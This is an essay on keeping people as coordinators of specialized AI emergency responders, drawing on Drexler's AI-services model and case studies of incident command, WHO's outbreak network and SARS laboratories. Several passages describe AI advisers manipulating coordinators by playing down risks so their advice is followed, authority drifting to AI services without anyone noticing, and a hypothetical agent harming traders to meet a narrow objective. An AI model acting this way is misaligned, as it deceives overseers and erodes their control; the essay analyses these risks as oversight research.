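# People as the coordinators of specialized AI responders: lessons from incident command, outbreak networks and computer emergency teams

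## The proposal: many limited AI services, joined by people

An emergency response needs many specialists working at once. When a new disease appears in a city, somebody has to notice the unusual cases, and others have to sequence the pathogen's genome, move medicines and tell the public what to do. A coordinator, which may be one person or a staffed office, has to combine their work and decide what the response as a whole will do.

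AI systems can take on a growing share of the specialist work, which leaves open who should coordinate it. One proposal for defending societies against fast-moving threats, such as epidemics and attacks on computer networks, is to use many specialized AI responders and keep people as the coordinators. Each responder is a service that does one task, such as detection, analysis or repair. The rival design makes a central AI agent the coordinator, so that it directs the other services and decides what the whole response does.

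### AI as a set of services

The proposal descends from the model of "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, started from what AI systems do for their users, such as translating texts, recognising faces and steering cars. In his model, when no existing service meets a need, other services design, train and test a new one. He claimed that this process would eventually produce services covering everything a general-purpose agent could do, with no such agent at the centre. He was arguing against a view then common among people who study the risks of AI, that advanced AI would arrive as a single agent that has a goal, makes its own plans, acts on them and rewrites itself to get better at all of this.

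Translation was his standard example. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. The task ends when the translation is finished, and it doesn't require plans about the wider world.

People who expected a single agent often leaned on a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if to maximize the expected value of a utility function, a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome. From there it seemed a short step to the view that capable AI systems, or any collection of them, would behave as one maximizer with designs on the whole world. Drexler replied that the conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does a system that acts only once, because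 neither can contradict itself. Nor does consistency in the parts carry over to the whole. The textbook case comes from voting: three advisers can each hold a perfectly consistent ranking of plans A, B and C, and still produce a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. (This is also a fair illustration of why a response needs somebody to decide.)

Drexler saw a safety benefit in keeping the services separate. Developers can test each service on its own, set several to compete on the same problem, and use some to criticise the output of others. But he conceded that services that feed into each other might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and wrote that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems.

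He also never required people to coordinate the services. In the 2019 model, some services coordinate others, and a complete set would include one that presents all the rest to the user as a seamless whole. The emergency proposal adopts his division of labour but adds the restriction that society does not automate the coordinating service.

### One model, many roles

In 2019 Drexler expected different kinds of service to run on largely separate systems. Developers have since built language models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions with little more than a change of instructions, and these models have found plenty of buyers. This weakened one of his arguments, that combining many abilities in a single system would add a great deal of complexity for little reward.

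In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler described an arrangement in which some models draft competing plans, others criticise the drafts, and others carry out the chosen plan within a fixed schedule and budget. The arrangement specifies roles and how they relate, and he added that one large model could in principle fill every role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compared this to how institutions already run big projects, and left the choice among plans to people advised by AI systems.

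This change matters in emergencies for two reasons. First, in the older picture, a supply-planning service could not have run an outbreak response because it could only plan supplies. The same service built on a general model may be able to do the coordinator's job, and only its instructions and permissions stop it. Second, four responders that run on one underlying model can all make the same mistake, so four reports that agree may be little stronger evidence than one. Experts from four separate agencies make their mistakes somewhat more independently.

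In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) observed that some AI models were already directing sets of specialized models. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler in *Import AI 441* with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first reach people as many interacting services. Clark concludes that people need to think about the institutions that direct these services.

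One reader who replied to Drexler was unconvinced that people would be able to keep control of the structure. This reader argued that a system of many parts has properties that none of the parts has, and that corporations made up of decent people regularly do harm. Once the problems outgrow what people can supervise, an "open agency" becomes an AI system with many components, which is roughly what Drexler wanted to avoid. Whether that happens depends on how much people can supervise, which researchers can study.

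### The four jobs of the integrating layer

The integrating layer of the response is the person or machine that joins the specialists' work. It combines their findings, sets priorities among them, assigns resources, and settles conflicts.

In an invented example, four AI responders work on an outbreak in a port city. The detection service, which reads hospital admissions, flags fourteen cases of severe pneumonia at two hospitals. The genome service finds that sequences from five patients are nearly identical and identifies a live-animal market as the likely source. The supply service proposes sending all 6,000 available courses of an antiviral drug to the two hospitals. The public-information service drafts a warning that names the market.

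Suppose first that the coordinator is a person. She rings the hospital laboratory and learns that all five sequences came from the same hospital. No responder had this fact, and combining it with the genome result shows her that the result covers only part of the cluster. She puts protecting hospital staff ahead of searching for the source. She releases 4,000 courses of the drug and keeps 2,000 for a neighbouring town whose hospital always reports late. She still has to settle the conflict over the warning. An early warning would bring patients in for testing, but it would ruin the market's traders for nothing if the second hospital's cases turn out to have another source. She publishes the symptoms at once and withholds the market's name until more sequences arrive. By now it is three in the afternoon, and the drugs have been in a warehouse for most of the day.

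A central machine agent could instead receive the same four outputs, with an instruction to minimize infections over the next fourteen days. By five past nine, it would have ranked the tasks, sent out all 6,000 courses and published the warning. The warning would name the market, because fewer visits there mean fewer expected infections and the instruction doesn't cover harm to the traders. Nobody would have called the laboratory. A better instruction and a link to the laboratory's records would fix both faults, and the drugs would leave nearly six hours earlier. If the market really was the source, patients would probably do better under the machine agent.

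The two runs use the same responders. They differ in how long it took to join the responders' work, which facts were available for doing so, which interests counted, and who will have to explain the decision to the traders.

### Approving, supervising, and setting rules in advance

"People stay in charge" can describe three quite different arrangements, depending on a person's role when a machine is about to act.

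In one arrangement, the human coordinator approves each action. A request is anything a responder sends her for a decision, whether a finding, a question or a proposed action, and nothing happens until she answers. She can therefore judge every request, but each one has to wait for her.

Or she may supervise with the power to stop an action, so that the drugs leave the warehouse unless she halts them. This suits deliveries much better than public warnings, because a lorry can turn round but nobody can recall a warning once people have read it. It also depends on her watching and understanding what she sees in time to act.

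People can also set rules in advance. In March, the city's health officials decide that the supply service may send up to 500 courses of medicine, without asking, to any hospital with three confirmed cases. In October, a hospital confirms its third case and the service sends the medicine within seconds. This is a pre-authorized action. People made the decision seven months earlier, based on what they could foresee then.

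One coordinator can hold all three positions on the same day, for different actions, and most workable designs would probably mix them. In 2019, Drexler drew a similar distinction between participating in a process, monitoring it, and guiding it, which meant setting its objectives and assessing its results. He argued that only participation has to slow the process down, because monitoring and guidance can happen outside it. But his argument was about basic research on AI technology, and he explicitly excluded applications with direct effects on the world. Emergency response has such effects, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

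A different argument in the same report comes closer. Drexler expected people to hand fast "tactical" decisions to machines, as they already do in missile defence and high-frequency trading, and to keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, for themselves. People can slowly develop a strategy that includes very fast reactions. His example was American nuclear planning, which officials revised over decades and which provides for a counterstrike at short notice. He also reasoned that a machine good enough to make excellent decisions is good enough to offer people an excellent set of options.

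But many decisions in an emergency are neither clearly tactical nor clearly strategic. Routing a shipment of drugs is tactical. Closing the port would be strategic if there were a month to think about it. Naming the market falls somewhere between, because it must be decided within hours and the consequences last for years.

### The argument in four premises

The case for people as the integrating layer of an AI-assisted response rests on four premises:

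1. Human structures already join specialists who do not share an employer or a field.
2. AI responders can take those specialists' places.
3. The human part of the arrangement can keep up.
4. People still make the decisions in substance.

All four have to hold. The history of emergency management bears mostly on the first, and a good record there would not establish the others.

A coordinator gets more than findings from a human specialist, so replacing specialists with AI responders is a bigger change than it looks. An epidemiologist on loan from another agency can mention that the data look odd, argue against an order, and answer to her own employer for a mistake. Software that matches her findings may do none of these things. It will also work faster, which raises the concern that human coordinators won't keep up. Structures that developed around people who write a few reports a day may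 have to handle hundreds of requests an hour, and critics of the proposal expect anyone who insists on human coordination to lose out to those who drop it.

Whether people decide "in substance" is harder to pin down. A coordinator who signs whatever the screen recommends is still, on paper, the decision-maker. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias, and the way developers train an advisory system can make it worse. Let p be the chance that the coordinator follows a piece of advice, v the value of the result if she does, and u the value if she does not. A service that its developers have optimized for results will maximize

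pv + (1 − p)u

and whenever v is larger than u it can raise the total by raising p, for instance by playing down a risk. Drexler proposed to optimize for v alone, the value of the result given that the client takes the advice. Persuasion then gains the service nothing, because p has dropped out of the sum. He did not expect the market to reward this. Advisers that compete for users have every reason to be appealing, and he thought that many would be.

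Even when the AI services give honest advice, it is unclear how much of the plan comes from the coordinator. Another reader who responded to Drexler calculated how much information a person adds by picking from a menu. Choosing among four billion proposals adds 32 bits, about as much as four typed characters, while a serious plan runs to at least thousands of characters. By the same measure, a coordinator who picks one of four plans adds two bits. The reader suggested repeated feedback, in which the coordinator compares two drafts and the system revises, so that each round adds another bit. Bits may be a poor measure of importance, since whether to close the port is a single bit and could be the decision that matters most, but the machine still supplied the rest of the plan and selected which plans the coordinator saw.

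A coordinator also faces a tradeoff between keeping up with her responders and judging their requests carefully. She can always keep up by approving requests unread, or judge carefully by letting the queue grow. Evidence that people did one is therefore weak support for the proposal unless it shows that they also did the other.

The premise about human structures is the easiest to check, because three of them have been at work for decades.

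Fire agencies in California developed the Incident Command System after the 1970 wildfires, and American emergency services now use it for events as different as floods and oil spills. It places people from many employers under one commander, or under a small group of commanders from the agencies with legal authority.

The World Health Organization set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network in 2000 as a partnership of public-health institutes, laboratories, United Nations bodies and aid organizations. The partners lend experts to countries with an outbreak, and WHO coordinates the partners but does not own them.

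The US Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet. National teams now receive reports of security incidents and software flaws, and coordinate the response among companies and agencies, most of which they have no power to command.

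## Case studies of the Incident Command System

### The fires of 1970

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major fires burned half a million acres of southern California, killed 16 people and destroyed nearly 700 buildings. Federal, state, county and city fire services all turned out and were willing to help one another, but they lacked the means to do it well. Chase (1980), in *FIRESCOPE*, a report on the research programme that followed, put one problem ahead of the others: the agencies had no central source of information about the fires across the region. Nobody could say which fire most needed the next free engine, and each agency had to find its own reinforcements. Crews from different agencies worked the same fireline with different radio frequencies and different words for things. (A "tanker" could be an aircraft or a lorry full of water, depending on who was asking for it.)

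The US Forest Service gives a longer list of problems. Too many people reported to one supervisor, lines of authority were unclear, and the objectives of the response were vague or missing, which the agency calls "probably the worst problem".

A House subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research and at first wanted the laboratory at Riverside to concentrate on detecting and mapping fires from the air. The researchers and the fire agencies soon concluded that better maps would not be enough, because the agencies also needed a way to act on them together. An AI service that detects outbreaks sooner could have the same limit if responders have no way to act together on its warnings.

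Seven agencies joined FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies). They never reached the full consensus that the designers had hoped for, and the money to build the system didn't arrive during the research phase, so the researchers delivered specifications instead of equipment. Still, by 1980 all seven agencies had tested and adopted the common terms, the organization and the procedures. A 1974 economic study, made before anyone had used the design, suggested that it could save more than 15 percent of what the region spent on fire protection and lost to wildfires each year.

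The Incident Command System, which organizes people at a single fire, was half of the design. The other half, the Multiagency Coordination System, shares out scarce engines and aircraft among several fires through a regional centre that collects requests and tracks what each agency has left. Unlike a commander at a fire, the centre had no operational authority of its own, so senior officers from the agencies had to meet there and agree on who would get what. AI responders that serve several emergencies at once would need both systems.

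The design included machines from the beginning. Aircraft with infrared scanners would send fire maps to the command post. A computer model, in today's terms a specialized responder, would use data on a new fire to estimate in under five minutes how likely the crews already on the road were to contain it. If the odds looked poor, a dispatcher could send more crews before the first ones arrived.

### One organization per incident

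An incident has one organization, however many agencies respond, and an incident commander is responsible for the whole operation. Four section chiefs work under the commander. The operations chief directs the crews in the field. The 1980 version called this section Suppression and Rescue, reflecting the system's origins in firefighting. The planning chief gathers information on the situation and on every unit at the scene, predicts what will happen next and prepares alternative plans. The logistics chief finds food, fuel, beds, radios and more crews, and the finance chief tracks costs. The commander also has a safety officer, who may stop an unsafe action without asking first.

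These posts are filled only when the incident requires them. At a small grass fire, one captain may command, plan and direct the hoses. As the fire grows, she hands functions to other people, and at a very large fire several people may share what began as one job. People leave the posts as the work runs out.

Span of control, the number of people or units that one supervisor directs, largely determines when a function splits. The traditional guidance is three to seven, with five as the target. In the 2017 edition of its national doctrine, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) kept five subordinates per supervisor as the optimum but accepted that incidents often call for other ratios. Five fire engines, for example, can form a strike team under one leader, so that a supervisor can direct them as a single unit. If there are too many strike teams for the operations chief to direct,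 she groups them into divisions, usually by area, and the divisions into branches. Each new layer reduces the number of people reporting directly to a supervisor, but messages must then pass through one more person on the way up.

A fire that crosses from a national forest into Los Angeles County is harder to command because each agency keeps legal responsibility for its own land unless it agrees otherwise. The agencies therefore use unified command, in which commanders from the agencies with legal authority work together at one command post, agree on one set of objectives and approve one plan. Crews on loan generally stay under their own officers, who take direction from the agency responsible for the area. One agency often leads, depending on the kind of incident, and the lead can pass to another as things change. For instance, the police may take over the lead from the fire service once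 the fire is out and a criminal investigation begins.

All of this requires people to use terms the same way. Chase argued that agencies had to use the terms and the structure every day, even on small fires they fought alone. Otherwise, firefighters would have to learn two systems and switch at about the worst time, as an incident grew.

### From one plan to the next

The first plan at an incident may be a few lines on a briefing form. If the response continues, the commander divides it into operational periods, often of 12 or 24 hours, and the staff write an incident action plan for each period while crews are still carrying out the previous one.

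The commander begins by setting objectives, such as "Keep the fire south of Canyon Road until 18:00 tomorrow." This objective sets a result and a deadline but leaves the method open.

The operations chief then works out how to achieve the commander's objective. For each division, she lists the work and the crews it requires, then subtracts the crews already there. If Division A needs six strike teams and has four, she is two short. Logistics may be able to get one there by dawn. For the other, either another division has to give up a team or the commander has to accept a weaker objective. The staff decide which before anyone writes the plan. The safety officer checks the same list for hazards.

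At the planning meeting, each section chief confirms that the section can support the plan, and the commander approves it. The planning staff assemble the written plan, which contains the objectives, an assignment sheet for each division, a list of radio channels, a map and a weather forecast. Supervisors for the next period receive it at a briefing, where they can ask questions, and then brief their crews. While those crews work, the staff compare the results with the objectives and start the next plan.

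The cycle is slow partly to give a few people time to reconcile hundreds of demands. It also lets a crew leader work for hours without asking anyone, because she knows the objective and what the neighboring crews are doing. Supervisors can still adjust tactics as the fire moves, and the commander can abandon a plan that no longer fits. Drexler expected people to direct fast machines in much the same way, making strategy slowly but leaving room for quick reactions. A 12-hour cycle suits wildfires and human shifts, but there is no reason to think it would suit the response to a computer worm.

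### One team, from check-in to release

Suppose a wildfire threatens a warehouse full of farm chemicals. The operations chief asks for a hazardous-materials team, logistics places the order, and a neighbouring county sends six people under a captain.

Arriving teams report first to a check-in point, where a clerk from the planning section records each team's agency, unit number, type and equipment. From then on, a card in a rack shows where the team is and whether it is active, available or out of service. Chase described colour-coded cards of this kind and warned that they would be hard to maintain under a heavy load, when good tracking matters most. The designers wanted a computer to track teams at large incidents, with the cards as a backup.

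The team waits in a staging area until the next operational period. Under the new plan, it joins Division C, and its captain gets a task, a supervisor and a radio channel. At the briefing, she asks which way the wind will turn after dark, because smoke from the warehouse could be poisonous. The supervisor of the division downwind hadn't thought about the warehouse, so he moves his crews' planned sleeping area.

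During the shift, the captain takes orders only from the supervisor of Division C. At two in the morning she finds drums that are not on the owner's list. She pulls her people back on her own authority and radios a request to close the road downwind. She can't close it herself, because the road runs through another division, which uses it to bring in water. The operations chief listens to both supervisors and closes the road for an hour.

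Once the warehouse is safe, the planning section lists the team as surplus. The captain returns the borrowed radios to logistics and signs the time records for finance, and her people sleep before they drive home. The clerk takes the team's card out of the rack only after these steps are done. If the fire turns that night, the commander will know that the team of six is no longer at the warehouse.

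### How a bureaucracy stays flexible

In a 2001 study, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts tried to explain why a fire department that used the Incident Command System seemed to avoid becoming rigid in fast-changing emergencies. The system resembles a bureaucracy, with its forms, ranks and job titles, and organization theorists had long held that strict roles and rules make organizations efficient in stable conditions but rigid in unstable ones. Bigley and Roberts had no hypothesis to test and built their explanation inductively from what they learned about how the department ran its incidents.

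Officers kept changing the organization during an incident, adding posts as the incident grew and closing them as it shrank. They also moved people between roles, which worked because the roles were standard and the firefighters knew more than one of them. If an approach was failing, officers could pull everyone back and reorganize around a different one, as when crews leave a burning building and fight the fire from outside.

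Authority could also move without anyone changing rank. An officer with special knowledge of a problem might in practice make the decisions about it while a more senior officer stayed formally in command. Bigley and Roberts called this "authority migrating". Later evidence suggests that expertise is only one way people gain authority. In *Searching for Unity*, Colella (2015) interviewed 75 experienced incident commanders in and around Pittsburgh about how unified command teams work. He discusses routes to leadership including legal authority, deference to somebody with greater expertise, and a strong personality.

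Bigley and Roberts also found that the department let firefighters improvise with tools or depart from routines, as long as they served the commander's objectives and did not endanger others. A crew might force a door with whatever tool was at hand, but it could not open a roof on its own initiative, because the extra air might drive the fire towards people inside. Firefighters had to know what others were doing to judge these limits, and officers worked hard to build a shared picture of the incident and pass it on when one commander relieved another.

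The study covered one department and had no comparison group, so it can suggest how the system might work but not how much difference it makes. The people in it also shared an employer and a trade. Bigley and Roberts, as quoted in Nash's *The Incident Command System*, wrote only that organizations built on the system "may perform more reliably" in extreme conditions than those built on other approaches.

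### A hierarchy that depends on trust

An emergency involving many agencies is a stricter test of the Incident Command System, because most responders have a boss somewhere else. Donald Moynihan, who studies public administration, compared several American emergencies that involved the system, including wildfires in California, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the attack on the Pentagon in 2001, an outbreak of Exotic Newcastle disease among poultry, and Hurricane Katrina.

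Moynihan found that each response, though a hierarchy on the organization chart, worked more like a network with a hierarchy laid over it. The agencies kept their own budgets, legal duties and priorities, and a commander had few ways to punish one that acted on its own. They followed direction largely out of trust, most of which came from earlier work together. The Arlington County fire department, which took command at the Pentagon, already knew its neighbours and the local FBI from joint training and everyday calls. In Louisiana four years later, many of the agencies did not know one another.

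Moynihan still thought the hierarchy mattered. In a passage that Nash quotes, he credited the system with reducing uncertainty, because the agencies gave up some of their autonomy and accepted a common way of managing the work. This is compatible with the importance of trust. Agencies will give up some autonomy to a commander they have reason to trust, and the standard roles define how much they give up and for how long.

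Trust is an uncertain explanation because comparisons of this kind rely heavily on reports people wrote afterward, and people who have just succeeded together tend to speak warmly of one another. A handful of emergencies that differ in size, cause and duration also can't show how much trust contributed to the result.

Colella did his fieldwork in Allegheny County, which has more than 450 public safety agencies. Unified command teams there often form in a hurry from whoever arrives. His main recommendation was to set up permanent teams of professionals who train together and can go wherever a local commander needs help.

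Researchers in the Netherlands followed fire, medical and police officers through 40 exercises over four years, and held 56 interviews about their experience. The officers could not always arrive at one coherent set of actions. They coped partly by working around procedures and by leaving each service to handle what it knew best, which takes a fair amount of confidence in the other services.

### Hurricane Katrina and the limits of the system

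After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government decided to extend the Incident Command System beyond the fire services. In a February 2003 directive, the president ordered a National Incident Management System, with incident command at its centre, for every level of government to use in every kind of emergency.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters in which federal urban search-and-rescue teams had taken part. In their view, the system works best when its users already belong to a community, the demands on them are routine, and few new groups and tasks emerge during the response. Search-and-rescue specialists often meet these conditions because they train to common standards, know one another, and are used to working in collapsed buildings. In a catastrophe, by contrast, neighbours form rescue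 parties, churches open shelters, and someone has to take on work that appears in no plan. Buck and colleagues thought that the system could bring order to parts of such an event, but that it was a mistake to treat it as a principle for all disaster management.

Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, met none of their conditions. The flood drove many local responders from their homes and cut off the telephones and radios needed to command them. Hundreds of organizations took part, as did private citizens in their own boats. Even the military had no single commander, because National Guard soldiers answered to state governors and regular troops answered to the president.

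It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the Incident Command System, because few people used it as its designers intended. Nash reports that the crisis management scholars Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard found the normal way of responding inadequate to the storm. The possible reasons include poor advance planning, weak political leadership and unqualified crisis managers, none of which an organization chart would have fixed. Supporters of the system can fairly reply that a method should not be judged by people who had not learned it, but if it works only among people who have, that seriously limits where it works, because strangers always turn up to a catastrophe.

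*A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017) traces this long-running dispute to three sources: people disagree about what kind of system it is, have disasters of different sizes in mind, and look at responders who implemented it more or less well. The 2026 edition of StatPearls, a medical reference work, still describes the system as easily scalable to an event of any size. The organization chart can certainly grow to any size, but Katrina gives good reason to doubt that the people in it can still coordinate as it grows.

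According to a student paper by Nash that relies on other people's accounts, agencies responding to the 2023 wildfires on Maui had no centralized command in the early phase, which made coordination harder. Even with a formal command structure, experienced commanders in the Amsterdam fire service have reported that they have little control over their frontline units at the start of a large emergency, whatever their rank. The first few hours of a response may therefore depend mostly on what the crews already know how to do.

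### How thin the evidence is

The Incident Command System has been used for half a century, but nobody seems to know how many lives or buildings it saves. Jensen and Thompson reviewed the research and described the pool of studies as "scant, but widening". The studies used different methods and together suggested that the system "may be limited in its usefulness". This conclusion is cautious and the evidence behind it is weak, so it does not prove that the system fails.

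Good evidence on how well the Incident Command System works is hard to get. Researchers cannot rerun a wildfire under a different command structure, and federal preparedness grants have required American agencies to adopt the system, which leaves few agencies without it for comparison. Much of the evidence comes from people who use the system. Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, for instance, collected the judgments of practitioners in California after 25 years. Practitioners know things that outsiders miss, but they have rarely worked under any other system. Good evidence is also scarce for the hospital version. Bahrami, Ardalan and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Affecting the Effectiveness of Hospital Incident Command System*, found 992 articles and other documents but could include only 48 in their analysis. Other researchers have turned to simulators, where they can repeat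 the same emergency.

Seibel (2016), in *Missing the Mark*, argued that nobody can judge the Incident Command System before finding out whether responders understand it, and he suspected that many didn't. Seibel, an assistant fire chief in Kentucky, described confusion among the first people to reach an incident about which parts of the system to set up and when. He attributed much of this to static online courses, which let students earn a certificate without discussing the material with an instructor or another student. An agency could then comply with federal rules on paper and still send people who did not know their role in the structure.

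The first premise of the argument for human coordinators is that human structures already bring together specialists from many employers. The case studies give this premise fairly solid support for familiar emergencies handled by people who have trained together, but much weaker support for catastrophes in which strangers must work together. They don't show how much of the success was due to the structure rather than the skill of the people in it.

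### What AI responders could take over from it

The record-keeping would transfer most easily to AI responders. An AI responder could check in as the hazardous-materials team did, by registering its owner, task, current status and the conditions under which it performs well. The rule that each unit has one supervisor would settle who may give it instructions. Release may be even more important for software than for people because, unlike a team that has gone home, a service that keeps its passwords and permissions after the emergency can still act on any system they give it access to.

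Clear objectives would also help, though they would have to spell out more for AI responders than for people. The captain at the warehouse already knew that six lives were worth more than the building. People who write objectives for AI responders have to decide how much of this kind of knowledge they can leave unstated, and the port-city example, in which the machine named the market, shows what can happen when they leave out too much. With adequate objectives, an incident action plan could also serve as a set of pre-authorized actions. People would approve the plan for the next operational period, and the services would act within it at their own speed and send a coordinator a request for anything outside it. The period might have to be much shorter than 12 hours.

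Modular growth also works with AI responders, but supervisors' attention limits it. A coordinator can start twenty more copies of an analysis service in a minute, far faster than logistics could find twenty more analysts. However, the limit of about five subordinates per supervisor exists because each subordinate takes attention, and the extra copies add no human supervisors. If the copies reported to one another, machines would fill the middle of the hierarchy, where people now combine findings and settle most of the conflicts.

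Other strengths of the system came from the specialists themselves. FIRESCOPE's designers wanted daily practice, common training and minimum qualifications for anyone who might go to a multiagency incident. Developers can also test an AI service against a standard, probably more thoroughly than a fire chief can test a captain, but an update can change the service between emergencies. A commander who has worked with a captain for ten years has some idea of how she will behave in a difficult emergency. After an update, experience with the old version of a model is less useful for predicting how the new one will behave.

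Agencies also trusted each other because each had something to lose. A fire department that let its neighbours down would need their help the following summer. An AI responder has no comparable stake in the future, but the company that supplies it does, and contracts or legal liability might provide some of the same basis for trust.

The difference between the captain and an AI responder is less clear when it comes to speaking up. The 1980 fire model could only return an estimate. Present language models can take part in a briefing and answer follow-up questions, so an AI responder might well have mentioned the wind. But the captain had a reason outside her assignment to mention it, and a listener with time to hear her. If forty AI services each raise a concern, the coordinator has to work out which one is like the captain's question, and she may start to ignore them all.

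American wildland firefighters also have a formal procedure for turning down an assignment they consider unsafe. A supervisor who offers the assignment to another crew must tell them that the last crew refused it and why. Developers could build a similar rule into AI responders. It would protect people less if the responders shared an underlying model, because the second responder would probably give the same answer as the first.

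Some agencies have already had to adapt the Incident Command System for crises in which specialists mainly supply knowledge. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed the system's roles and used the adapted version during the H1N1 influenza crisis. A wildfire commander usually knows what the problem is and needs crews to put the fire out, but specialists responding to a new disease first have to work out what it is, and they may disagree. Most AI responders would also mainly supply knowledge.

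The migration of authority is the most awkward part of incident command to apply to AI responders. In the fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and on the whole this was a strength. If an AI service is the best source of knowledge about a problem, the same habit would give it the decisions, with no change to the organization chart and perhaps without anyone noticing. A senior fire officer who defers to a junior one can usually follow the reasoning and take the decision back, but a coordinator who can't follow the reasoning behind a service's decisions has little basis for knowing when to do that.

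## Case studies of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network

### A network that has to ask

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) has to ask a virologist in Melbourne to travel to an outbreak and ask the affected country's government to admit her, because the World Health Organization can't order either to do so. An incident commander, by contrast, can order a borrowed crew to another part of the fire.

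Before the network existed, many organizations sent their own teams to outbreaks with little coordination. Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, call some of these operations "chaotic and fragmented". At a three-day WHO meeting in Geneva in April 2000, 121 people from 67 institutions agreed to form the network. Its missions support national health authorities and go only where a government has invited them or asked for help.

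Institutions join the network, and individuals take part through them. GOARN lists over 310 partners. A steering committee of 21 partners approves the work plan and admits new members. It leaves the coordination of missions to an operational support team at WHO's headquarters in Geneva and in its regional offices. WHO also raises much of the money. When outside reviewers asked the partners about this arrangement, most recognised WHO as the dominant partner and thought the balance about right. (Mackenzie chaired the steering committee and Drury managed the network, so their account is a view from inside.)

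GOARN's field operation is smaller than its membership suggests. Salmon and Effler (2025), in *Twenty-four years of response*, count 3,635 experts sent to 184 operations between April 2000 and the end of 2024, for about 121,000 days of work in total. That averages about 13 people in the field worldwide at a time. GOARN can find experts with rare skills for a country that lacks them, but it could never staff the response to a large epidemic.

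The steering committee of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network noticed early on that the partners had plenty of epidemiologists, microbiologists and clinicians, but few people who could lead a team or coordinate a whole response. So in 2005 the network began running courses in outbreak leadership. AI responders would add to the supply of specialists, which was already larger than the supply of leaders and coordinators.

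### One deployment, from alert to return

In a hypothetical case, dengue is spreading in a small island state, and the only hospital laboratory can't keep up with the tests. WHO, a government or another health partner can raise an alert, and in this case a doctor at the health ministry does so by calling WHO's country office.

The ministry and WHO then assess the risk together, looking at how fast the disease is spreading and which skills the island lacks. They conclude that it needs a laboratory scientist for six weeks. A scientist will come only if the ministry asks for one, and it might decide not to, for example because the tourist season is about to start.

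WHO's operational support team posts requests for staff on a website for the network's partners. Each request describes the outbreak, the work, the qualifications required and how long the job will last. Each partner has a designated contact called a focal point. At a hospital in Brisbane, the focal point thinks of a colleague with the right experience and finds out whether her laboratory can spare her. WHO covers her travel, insurance and daily expenses but pays no wage, so the hospital will have to keep paying her salary and find somebody to do her usual work.

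The focal point uploads an offer. WHO's team checks it against the requirements and forwards suitable offers to the ministry, which picks the scientist. She signs a short contract with WHO, attends a briefing and flies out. On the island she works alongside WHO's incident management team and the national health authorities, under terms of reference the ministry agreed in advance. If she thinks the hospital is testing the wrong patients, she can say so, but the ministry decides whether to change the policy. Missions usually last four to six weeks. Afterwards WHO debriefs her and she returns to Brisbane. Some experts stay on to train local staff.

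The ministry can decline to ask for help, the hospital can decline to offer it, and the ministry can turn down an offer. A fire crew's home agency consents once, when it lends the crew, and the crew takes orders after that.

The arrangement also splits the integrating layer. The ministry sets priorities and settles conflicts within the island, but nobody clearly does so between countries. If two islands want the same scientist, her hospital may in effect choose between them when it decides which request to answer.

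### SARS and the eleven laboratories

On 12 March 2003, WHO issued a global alert about a severe pneumonia that was spreading among hospital staff in Asia. The disease was soon named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), but nobody knew its cause. Without a test, doctors could do little except isolate patients and quarantine their contacts.

WHO staff spent the weekend of 15 and 16 March telephoning laboratories with long experience of identifying viruses. Every laboratory they asked agreed to join, and eleven laboratories in nine countries started work on the problem on Monday, according to WHO (2003).

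These laboratories normally competed, so they needed rules. Members could use each other's data only for the joint project. Anyone who wanted to share a result outside the group needed permission from the laboratory that produced it. WHO also kept the laboratory data separate from governments' official case reports, to avoid discrepancies between the two.

Stöhr, the WHO virologist who coordinated the work, reported that the members used a secure website to share microscope pictures, testing protocols and primer sequences. Primers are the short pieces of DNA that a test uses to find a virus's genes. The members held daily teleconferences. They also sent each other samples, so that several laboratories could examine material from the same patient by different methods.

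For the first few days, the evidence pointed to the wrong virus. On 18 March, German scientists reported what looked like a paramyxovirus, a member of the family that includes measles. A team in Hong Kong had ambiguous results for one virus in that family, human metapneumovirus. The Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered metapneumovirus sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to collect samples, and by 21 March it had established that they contained no metapneumovirus. Later that day, scientists at the University of Hong Kong emailed the group to say they had isolated a different agent from two patients. Antibodies to this agent rose in people with SARS and were absent from old blood donations. An American laboratory saw coronavirus-like particles on 22 March and confirmed from a genetic sequence the next day that the virus was a coronavirus.

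So the laboratories had a strong candidate for the cause within a week. Proof took longer because several laboratories kept finding metapneumovirus in some patients, and both viruses might have been needed to cause SARS. The Rotterdam scientists settled this by infecting monkeys. Monkeys given only the coronavirus developed the full disease, while those given only metapneumovirus had little more than a runny nose. On 16 April, thirty days after the laboratories began work, WHO announced the result in *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003). It credited all 13 laboratories then in the group, including two in China that had joined late.

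It's hard to know how much time the collaboration saved. LeDuc and Barry (2004), in *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century*, note that laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and the United States isolated the virus almost simultaneously, which suggests that one of them would have found it soon enough alone. The daily calls may have helped more with the false lead. A laboratory working alone could have announced metapneumovirus as the cause and sent everyone else after it for weeks. Instead, the people who knew that virus best had checked the lead within three days. The check worked because the laboratories had different methods and expertise, so eleven copies of one AI model would not have given the same protection.

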